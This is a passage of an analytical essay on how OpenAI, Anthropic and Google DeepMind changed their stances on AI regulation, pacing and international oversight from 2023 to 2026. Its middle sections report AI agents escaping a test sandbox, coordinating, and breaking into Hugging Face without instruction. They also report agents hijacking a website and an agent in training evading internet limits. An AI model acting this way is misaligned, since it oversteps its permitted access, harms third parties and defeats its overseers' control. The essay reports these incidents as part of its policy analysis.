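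### The turn towards competition

In July 2024, Altman told Axios that the democratic world needed "to win" (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024). In a Washington Post article the next day, he said the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies, and AI that authoritarian states would use to extend their power. He wanted a US-led coalition, better protection against the theft of models, many more data centres and power plants, and clear rules on exports and foreign investment.

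Altman also wanted new ways to set international norms. He kept the IAEA idea as "just one potential model" and added two others. One would connect the new national AI safety institutes and set up a fund to help countries that committed to "democratic AI protocols" expand their computing power. The other was modelled on ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. He also thought the West had to keep talking to China.

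The proposal for an international body therefore survived in a weaker form. In 2023 Altman had thought the world would likely need an inspectorate eventually. Now an inspectorate was one of three options, and the other two would not obviously inspect anyone. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) mentioned ICANN in its summary of the four demands, but not the IAEA.

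The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for safety laws, called the safety part of the plan "vaporware" in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*. It complained that Altman wanted investments that would help his business and no immediate regulation. The group was right about regulation, but protecting models from theft would make the world safer as well as help his business.

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Supporting federal licences is compatible with opposing a state law, but the argument would have been more convincing if OpenAI had been pressing Congress for an equally strict federal law at the time. Two former OpenAI researchers,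 William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, publicly complained that Altman kept calling for regulation and then opposed it when a legislature was about to pass some.

In March 2025, OpenAI advised the Trump administration on the AI Action Plan. It proposed a voluntary partnership that would protect companies from state AI laws if they worked with federal testers. It called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and took DeepSeek's progress as a sign that the American lead was shrinking. It also cited competition with China when it asked for the freedom to train on copyrighted material. That May, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

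By then OpenAI had reversed its position on domestic licensing, with Altman rejecting a power he had asked for two years earlier. He had stopped promoting the international body in Washington, where the people in power disliked such bodies, but he had not rejected it, which made the idea easier to bring back.

| Date | Rules at home | Arrangements between states |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | New agency to observe and regulate developers | Similar regulation in every country |
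| May 2023 | Licences above a capability threshold | IAEA-style body, possibly with a cap on yearly progress |
| July 2024 | Security, infrastructure and export policy | US-led coalition; IAEA-style body as one option |
| March to May 2025 | Voluntary partnership; no compulsory approval before release | Export of American AI |
| June 2026 | Federal framework with independent assessment | Body that could help slow frontier development |
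| September 2026 | Compulsory safety rules for the leading laboratories | Compatible standards, including when to slow or stop |
| November 2026 | Proof of safeguards before each capability threshold | Shared limits on superintelligence relative to people |

### The return, before the break-in

OpenAI's tone began to change in November 2025. In *AI progress and recommendations*, the company asked frontier laboratories to agree on safety principles and on "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". This request to competitors did not yet involve an international authority.

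Altman publicly returned to that idea at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where he said the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate AI and respond quickly as it changed. His suggestion conflicted with the White House's position, as Michael Kratsios told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

By May, OpenAI supported a US-led global body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The 2024 coalition had been for "like-minded countries", with China as a partner for talks but not a member.

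In June OpenAI made separate proposals for domestic and international policy. The domestic proposal, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), set out a national framework based on existing state laws, with CAISI, the federal testing body, as the main safety institution. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator in this plan could not block a release. A week later, Dario Amodei proposed giving the government that power. OpenAI had moved towards compulsory assessment but had not returned to the licensing it proposed in 2023.

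In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wanted an international organisation that would let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They expected AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and thought commercial and national competition would make it hard for anyone to be careful alone. They said they had long believed in such an organisation. Altman had proposed one in 2023, but OpenAI's advice to the White House in 2025 did not mention the idea.

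On 1 July Altman described the organisation in the Financial Times as a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and share the technology with countries and companies that followed the rules. He hoped it would protect laboratories from the commercial pressure to race, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Access to American models would be a real incentive for most countries, but much less of one for China, which has strong models of its own. SiliconANGLE also doubts that outsiders could tell whether a laboratory was following the rules, because training happens in data centres that inspectors can't easily see into.

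### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had told them to attack it. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had made both less likely to refuse requests, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI said the agents were extremely focused on solving the test and had concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

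Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, while OpenAI had first given a different explanation. In both accounts, the agents used means that OpenAI would never have allowed to pursue a goal it had given them.

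Another incident became public in September. According to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, and company officials had known for weeks without telling the public. If the officials found out only that summer, this incident, like the break-in, cannot explain Altman's speech in New Delhi.

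### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, pointed out that the company itself had allowed its models to conspire with one another and then attack real systems.

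OpenAI began a second, broader pause in September. On September 20, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 it had also paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks. Brockman later said OpenAI had halted a quarter of its production engineering projects so engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

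OpenAI lost time during these pauses while its competitors carried on, so the pauses are better evidence of concern than a speech. They also had a simpler purpose, because a company whose agents keep escaping has to fix its security whatever it thinks about superintelligence. OpenAI alone decided when to end each pause.

### From Congress to the Security Council

Altman met officials in Washington in late July, soon after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to control the pace of AI development (CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*). On 9 September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, linked the request to the agents' escapes and to OpenAI's stated fear that AI would speed up its own development.

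Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, explained what OpenAI wanted from Congress, repeating proposals from its June blueprint:

- common tests and independent assessments;
- stronger cybersecurity and clear duties to report incidents;
- shared measures of how close AI is to improving itself without people.

Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, wanted the rules to cover only the few laboratories with the most capable systems. He asked governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed four Californian bills, including two on auditors and independent assessors, and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to support some of them. He said the "recent jump in capabilities" had changed the company's view.

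Such an admission is fairly rare in corporate lobbying, and others can check the stated reason against the dates. Lehane was less frank about New York. He listed the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI had supported but did not mention that Brockman had helped fund the group that campaigned against one of the act's authors.

On 12 September, the day he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, Altman told Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, that the industry had to put egos and competition aside. Two days later he added that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*. He said progress would remain rapid, but slower than it could be, because safety work takes time.

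Altman said OpenAI had started writing a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe, before some large reinforcement-learning runs. Earlier company frameworks mostly covered finished models, as Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'* explains. The change matters because a check on the finished model would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

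Before that month's UN meetings, OpenAI asked Washington to lead a global coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). The aim was to set common technical standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). A standard can specify how every laboratory should test for a dangerous ability without giving any international official the right to enter a data centre. An American government can accept such an arrangement more easily, but companies can also ignore it more easily.

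On 23 September Altman briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting that France had convened, the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, Altman spoke after Yoshua Bengio and said he largely agreed with him. Altman said the two main dangers were that people could lose control of the future to AI and that AI could concentrate power in too few hands.

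He asked for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare their evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted secure channels for reporting incidents quickly. He said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control.

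Altman probably meant that competition does not justify accepting a risk. Taken literally, though, his statement is stricter than anything OpenAI has asked of Congress. If no level of risk is acceptable, a laboratory that cannot rule out catastrophe has to stop, and few researchers would claim to have ruled it out for the next generation of models. Altman also told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again. The broad September pause followed within two days.

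### The three outcomes and the November essay

After signing the White House accord on voluntary controls, Altman called it "much better than nothing" and said more would be needed, according to Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*. In mid-October he told OpenAI's staff how the race might end, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* revealed. He described three outcomes:

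- An international body modelled on the IAEA would audit the most powerful systems before release and control the world's use of computing power.
- The leading laboratories would merge into a single organisation, like CERN, the European physics centre. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
- One developer would build a self-improving system first and cut its rivals off from the chips they needed, or "melt" their chips, in Altman's phrase. He called this the "Eliezer plan" and said it was terrible.

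Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) reports that Altman seemed to favour the first outcome and that OpenAI would choose which path to support within a year. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), he was unwilling to lose ground to rivals in the meantime. The name of the third plan is unfair to Eliezer Yudkowsky today, because he now wants a treaty under which nobody builds superintelligence. In 2022 he used the destruction of all such chips to illustrate what preventing an AI disaster might take.

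An authority that audits models before release could presumably refuse to approve one. Altman was therefore leaning towards giving an international body a power that he had said in 2025 would be disastrous for the US government to hold. He might reply that a national rule, unlike an international one, slows American companies without slowing their competitors. That distinction is coherent, but he had not made it in 2023, when he asked for both kinds of rule.

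On 30 November, four years after ChatGPT's launch, Altman and Brockman published an essay proposing two principles for shared standards. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the first would limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though the limit could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows, and the second would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Altman and Brockman ended with a promise that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

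The yearly cap that the company's leaders suggested in 2023 would let capability keep rising at a fixed pace even if safety research stalled. Under the new principle, a limit would stay at the same level until developers had better safeguards or people themselves became more capable.

OpenAI also proposed a unit of measurement, which its 2023 post had lacked. It wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, and it is as uncertain as someone guessing between eight equally likely words. A better model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. In general,

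perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next.

Perplexity is easy to calculate and harder to dispute than a vague description of intelligence. But companies would have to use the same test text and count words in the same way, because the result depends on both. Perplexity can also miss what makes an agent dangerous. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, and OpenAI paused that kind of training in August. The company proposes using other tests alongside perplexity. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* adds that the first threshold would depend on whether developers could still monitor their models well enough.

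The day after the essay appeared, Altman told an Amazon conference in Las Vegas that progress would accelerate again in 2027. He said OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to PTI's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). This is compatible with the limits discussed in the essay, because he had said in September that pacing would still allow rapid progress. But customers at the conference heard a different emphasis from the essay's readers, and OpenAI has not said which of its planned models would have to wait.

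### Explaining the turn

OpenAI began its turn towards competition while Biden was president and before the 2024 election, so the change of administration did not cause it. By then Altman had published his article on democratic AI and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. Altman also told Axios he would work with whoever won. The election result does help to explain how far the company then went, because asking a Republican Senate for licences in 2025 would have achieved nothing, and OpenAI needed the new administration's goodwill for other things.

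Above all, OpenAI needed data centres, and a company that wants public help to build quickly will find it easier to talk about beating China than about licences. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Altman stood beside him to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. That October, OpenAI (2025) told the White House that electricity was "a strategic asset" on which the American advantage in AI depended. Infrastructure was already one of Altman's four demands in July 2024, so the need for data centres fits the beginning of OpenAI's turn towards national competition as well as its later stages.

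DeepSeek released R1 six months after Altman's article, so Chinese progress came too late to start OpenAI's shift toward national competition. The model did give OpenAI a strong example to use in its advice to the White House.

Departures from OpenAI probably contributed to this change. Sutskever left two months before the article on democratic AI. The 2023 post thanked six other people, and at least four of them had left by the end of 2024, including Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for AGI, and Helen Toner, a member of the board that dismissed Altman. Most of the people who had thought hardest about an inspectorate were therefore gone, but Altman and Brockman remained, and either could have kept asking for one.

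### Explaining the return

Most of these causes do not explain OpenAI's return to supporting oversight well. Trump was still president, and his officials still opposed global governance. OpenAI still needed data centres, and Chinese models were getting stronger, which OpenAI had used as an argument against regulation in 2025. A change of staff does not explain the return either, because Lehane signed the advice of March 2025 and also announced the demand for compulsory rules in 2026.

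Altman revived the IAEA idea in February and in June asked for a body that could slow development, so the break-in cannot have started OpenAI's return to supporting international oversight. Some of OpenAI's later actions are consistent with a response to it, however. The company's June blueprint had already proposed incident-reporting rules, but in September OpenAI specified that developers should promptly notify any organisation whose security their models had breached. That month Altman also described the safety cases to be made before training, which address the kind of failure the company had just experienced. OpenAI also endorsed the further Californian bills after July, though Lehane attributed this to new capabilities, not the break-in.

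OpenAI explains the earlier part of its return to supporting oversight by saying that AI is beginning to automate AI research. The dates support this quite well. In October 2025 the company said it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the following month it called for ways to reduce racing. Altman and Pachocki gave the same reason in June 2026. OpenAI's managers could also see unreleased models, so they may have had evidence before outsiders did. The explanation's weakness is that OpenAI is still trying to automate AI research even though the prospect worries it.

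Commercial advantage could partly explain OpenAI's position at every stage. In 2023 OpenAI led the market, and licences for the largest models would have hindered later competitors. In 2025 it had more competitors and more to lose from delays. By summer 2026 the US government had briefly cut off access to two of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners, which made regular rules look better than sudden orders. OpenAI said in *Keeping America out in front on AI* that predictable reviews could lead to timely releases instead of becoming "an unpredictable bottleneck".

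OpenAI's planned sale of shares is harder to interpret. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reported the filing alongside the company's June call for a body that could slow development. Warnings about a product's power can impress investors, but a promise to hold the product back would not obviously raise the company's share price. In September 2026, Altman ruled out going public that year as fears about safety grew, according to a Business Today headline.

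Since its pauses, OpenAI has had a strong commercial reason to want common limits, because it lost time that its competitors did not have to lose. Concern for safety would also lead it to call for shared standards, so we cannot tell from such a call which motive mattered more. Support for giving an evaluator the power to block releases would be better evidence of concern for safety, because OpenAI could be kept from releasing a product even if every competitor faced the same rule. OpenAI's June blueprint did not give the evaluator that power, and the two principles in the November essay do not specify who would decide that OpenAI's safeguards were insufficient.

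## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: from company limits to a shared pace

In September 2023 Anthropic published its own rules for judging whether its safeguards were good enough, and promised to pause training if they were not. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and that September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. Over the same years Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went from proposing international institutions to proposing an American one.

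### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy was a set of conditional promises. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to strengthen its protections against misuse and theft before going further. The policy grouped these protections into numbered AI Safety Levels. Level 2 covered the models of 2023, and level 3 was for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left level 4 and above mostly undefined because it did not yet know what such models would require.

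In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said its policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards. The 2023 text already allowed exceptions in an extreme emergency, and in October 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without similar safeguards.

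Anthropic also hoped that competitors would copy the policy, in what it called a "race to the top", and that governments would act once a model crossed a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced level 3 protections, mainly filters that block dangerous questions and answers about biology and chemistry. There is no public record of Anthropic stopping a training run because of the policy.

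### A coalition with a lead

Anthropic had a policy for pausing, but it also wanted democracies to stay ahead. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei argued for a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly, deny chips to adversaries, use its lead to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it.

He still supported export controls after DeepSeek released R1. He told ChinaTalk that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier, and he thought this made the controls more important. In his view, DeepSeek's efficient methods made each chip more valuable, and the strongest future systems would still need millions of them.

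In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies, a decision that one of its executives told the Financial Times would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. In a 2026 paper on the rivalry between the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic credited export controls with protecting the democracies' lead in computing power and said the democracies' main task was not to waste that lead.

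### From state laws to compulsory tests

Anthropic was more hesitant about domestic rules. In July 2024 it asked for major changes to California's SB 1047, so that the state would punish companies for disasters instead of enforcing precautions beforehand. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, accepted many of the changes. In August Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

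Amodei later said he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, partly because of Anthropic's experience with its own policy. He argued that when a company writes a fixed list of requirements for future models, items that hardly matter can take up 95% of the work, while the list misses some of the biggest dangers. A company can correct its own list much more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws. It backed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025, and a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315, in early 2026. Anthropic had to change little to comply with these laws, because it already published much of what they require, and the laws made its competitors do the same. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei still called transparency laws "the right place to start" in January 2026.

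By June he wanted compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency or government-licensed private evaluators would run the tests. The government could block a model only over these dangers, and the law would have to protect companies from political favouritism. SB 1047, by contrast, would have let developers decide for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release.

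### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

In a post on 24 February announcing the new version of its policy, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change (Anthropic, 2026). The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and stronger models were available by the time the trial ended.

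The company also complained that governments had acted slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. It doubted that one company could meet the highest levels alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company sets itself public goals but does not promise to meet them. Every three to six months, it also publishes a report on the risks of its models, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most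 significant update so far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he preferred that it admit this openly rather than break them quietly.

The security argument is the strongest of Anthropic's reasons, because a promise doesn't protect anyone if nobody can keep it. Unclear test results are a weaker reason, because a company can treat a model as dangerous until it knows more, as Anthropic did when it introduced level 3. Governments' slowness is a poor reason to withdraw a voluntary promise, because such promises matter most when there is no law.

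### The turn to pacing

That June, Anthropic also said the world would benefit from having the option to slow AI development. In July, staff at several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The letter did not yet call for a slowdown.

The letter had 1,386 signatures by 19 September. Many signatories ran companies or led their research, although the letter was presented as coming from employees. They included Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

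Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September, asking companies to slow the improvement of their models. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the Hugging Face break-in, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computers. He proposed three steps, which need not happen in order:

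1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees. They check whether it follows its safety rules and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Governments would have to help, because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break competition law.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

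Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Banks already have a similar arrangement, in which government supervisors work alongside the staff.

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He wrote that studying the dangers of advanced AI on that year's models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can use them to learn how such behaviour arises. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

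The dates support his point about AI research better than his point about the break-in. In June, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic had already asked for the option to slow down. But the break-in may explain why he went from asking for that option to asking for an actual slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei set out principles for a law. He wanted risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules on the general pace of progress. He still considered a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

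### Pausing alone and slowing down together

A company can refuse to pause alone and still ask everyone to slow down without contradicting itself. Suppose Anthropic were two months ahead of OpenAI and paused for six months. OpenAI would catch up after two months, so the world would gain two months at most, and Anthropic would end up four months behind. If both companies paused, the world would gain the full six months and Anthropic would keep its two-month lead.

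But that reasoning was just as sound in 2023, when Anthropic made its promise. Anthropic says it had expected governments to help by the time the stricter levels applied. It therefore looks more like Anthropic backed out of a promise that was about to become hard to keep than like it changed its mind about competition. Other companies and governments have some reason to doubt its next promise.

The embedded evaluators partly address this doubt because they could report that Anthropic had broken its rules, but they could not stop it from rewriting them, as it did in February. A law could prevent that, so Amodei's request for a law is more convincing than another voluntary policy would be. In November he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a new promise to act alone, but he named no test for when it would apply, and Anthropic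 itself would decide.

### What the plan means for China

Amodei intends his slowdown to leave the United States ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants limits on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

A simple calculation shows why he combines these demands. Let *L* be the American lead in months, *s* the speed at which American companies advance after slowing down, and *c* China's speed, with 1 as the current American speed. If *c* is greater than *s*, the time the slowdown gains before China catches up is

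time gained = (1 − *s*) × *L* ÷ (*c* − *s*).

MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause, so *L* is 6. If China advances at full speed (*c* = 1), the formula shows a gain of six months however much American companies slow down, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. If export controls cut China's speed to three-quarters and American companies work at half speed, the slowdown gains 12 months. If China agrees to slow down as much as the United States does, it never catches up, so the formula sets no limit on the time gained. The calculation leaves out how much Chinese developers learn from American models, which means an American slowdown would slow them down too.

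Export controls therefore give democracies time to slow down, but they also make it harder to persuade China to join. Beijing would have to accept a slower pace while its rival withheld chips and kept its lead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The Decoder had called Amodei's June essay "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

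The best reply to this criticism also comes from the Cold War, when the United States and its allies restricted the sale of advanced technology to the Soviet Union for decades and still signed arms control treaties with it. But those treaties usually set similar limits for both sides, so an AI agreement that preserved an American lead would offer China less than they offered the Soviet Union. The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies cannot manage worldwide dangers alone, and wants a UN process on verification and a certifying body with wider membership.

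### Hassabis's international institutions

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google four years later. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that governments should begin with a scientific panel like the one on climate change. He hoped they would later add an AI safety research centre modelled on CERN, which many states fund together, and perhaps one day an inspectorate like the IAEA.

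In early 2025 Hassabis was still proposing an international project like CERN for the last stages of building AGI. A body like the IAEA would monitor unsafe projects elsewhere, and a kind of technical United Nations would give many countries a say in how AGI was used. The joint project would have eased competition between companies by having their best researchers work together, but it would also have required Google and its competitors to share their most valuable work.

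Google meanwhile moved closer to the national-lead position. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, it had promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises from its AI principles in February 2025. Announcing the change, Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on national security. Their argument was close to Amodei's. The new principles also made it easier for Google to compete for military contracts.

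### The American standards body

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis published a plan for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by American securities firms that polices them under government supervision. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the new body running before the end of the year.

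| | Hassabis's earlier proposals | His plan of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the most advanced AI | An international research project | Competing companies |
| Who checks it | An IAEA-style body | An American body, mostly paid for by the industry |
| Who has a say | Many countries | A board with a majority of independent experts |
| Main power | Monitoring unsafe projects | Testing models before release |

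Companies would at first submit models to the standards body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests worked well, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards, and the body would update them every three months at first. It would keep some tests secret to stop developers training models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories, according to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*.

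TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's plan within a day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares it with Amodei's proposal, which would let a federal agency block a model from the start. Hassabis's plan would be quicker to set up because it needs no new law at first, but companies could ignore it until it became compulsory.

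Hassabis described the American body as a first step towards international standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that the plan gives foreign developers little reason to take part except access to the American market. That access would matter to a Chinese company that sells its models to Americans, but not to one that publishes its weights for anyone to download or serves only customers in China.

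The same man made both the earlier proposal and this more modest one. He had spent months discussing the new plan with the Trump administration, which opposed new international bodies but might accept an American one. He also told Axios that he thought AGI was probably only a few years away, and states would need much longer than that to build another CERN. The administration's position and the short timeline both favour a plan that one country can start quickly.

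### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House was interested at first. Fortune (2026) cited a July Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal and that the Securities and Exchange Commission would supervise the body. On 15 September, OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

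The fullest account is The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which cites unnamed people familiar with the plan. They said the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, repeats that report and notes that the companies had originally wanted federal oversight. The project's existence is on the record, but the claims about its launch date and lack of oversight come from anonymous sources.

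Without government backing, the Standards Authority would lack what makes FINRA effective, and a company that disliked its findings could leave. American law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine members or expel them from the business. The commission must also approve FINRA's rules.

In October the White House and some leading companies released another voluntary document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left questions about frontier AI unanswered.

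The authority, as reported, would be much weaker than the agency Amodei asked for in June. He wrote in September that companies should set voluntary standards while legislators worked on laws, which take time, and this would explain the difference. That is reasonable as long as the companies keep pressing for legislation once they have their own body.

### Who gains from a slower race

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race whose speed it wanted to help set. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reported two profitable quarters in a row. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he does not want the industry to regulate itself.

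Amodei replies that Anthropic has long supported regulation, despite accusations that it was trying to capture the regulators. He also wants governments to require outside checks on the company, which partly answers Karpf's objection. Hassabis's plan would exempt startups and universities whose models are not at the frontier. But Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so he did not expect the leading companies to lose much.

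Whether pacing protects the leading companies depends on what the rules limit. A cap on how much each company may improve its models per year keeps the leader in front. If the rules instead set a level of capability that no company may pass without better safeguards, the leader has to stop first and the others can catch up, so a leader gives up more by supporting this kind of rule.

Anthropic says it can improve other companies' conduct most when it is ahead. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by trying to stay ahead, Anthropic makes the others go faster. Amodei admits this tension. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing when this requires a sacrifice, but not always.

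| Commitment | Cost so far |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–26 | No known pause before Anthropic withdrew it |
| Anthropic's level 3 safeguards, 2025 | Building and running the filters; "reasonable", by its own account |
| Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, 2025 | Low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, by an executive's estimate |
| Anthropic's support for disclosure laws, 2025–26 | Little, because it already disclosed much of the information |
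| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, 2026 | Outsiders see its secrets and can report its failures |
| Google's review of models before release, proposed in 2026 | None until the new body starts work |

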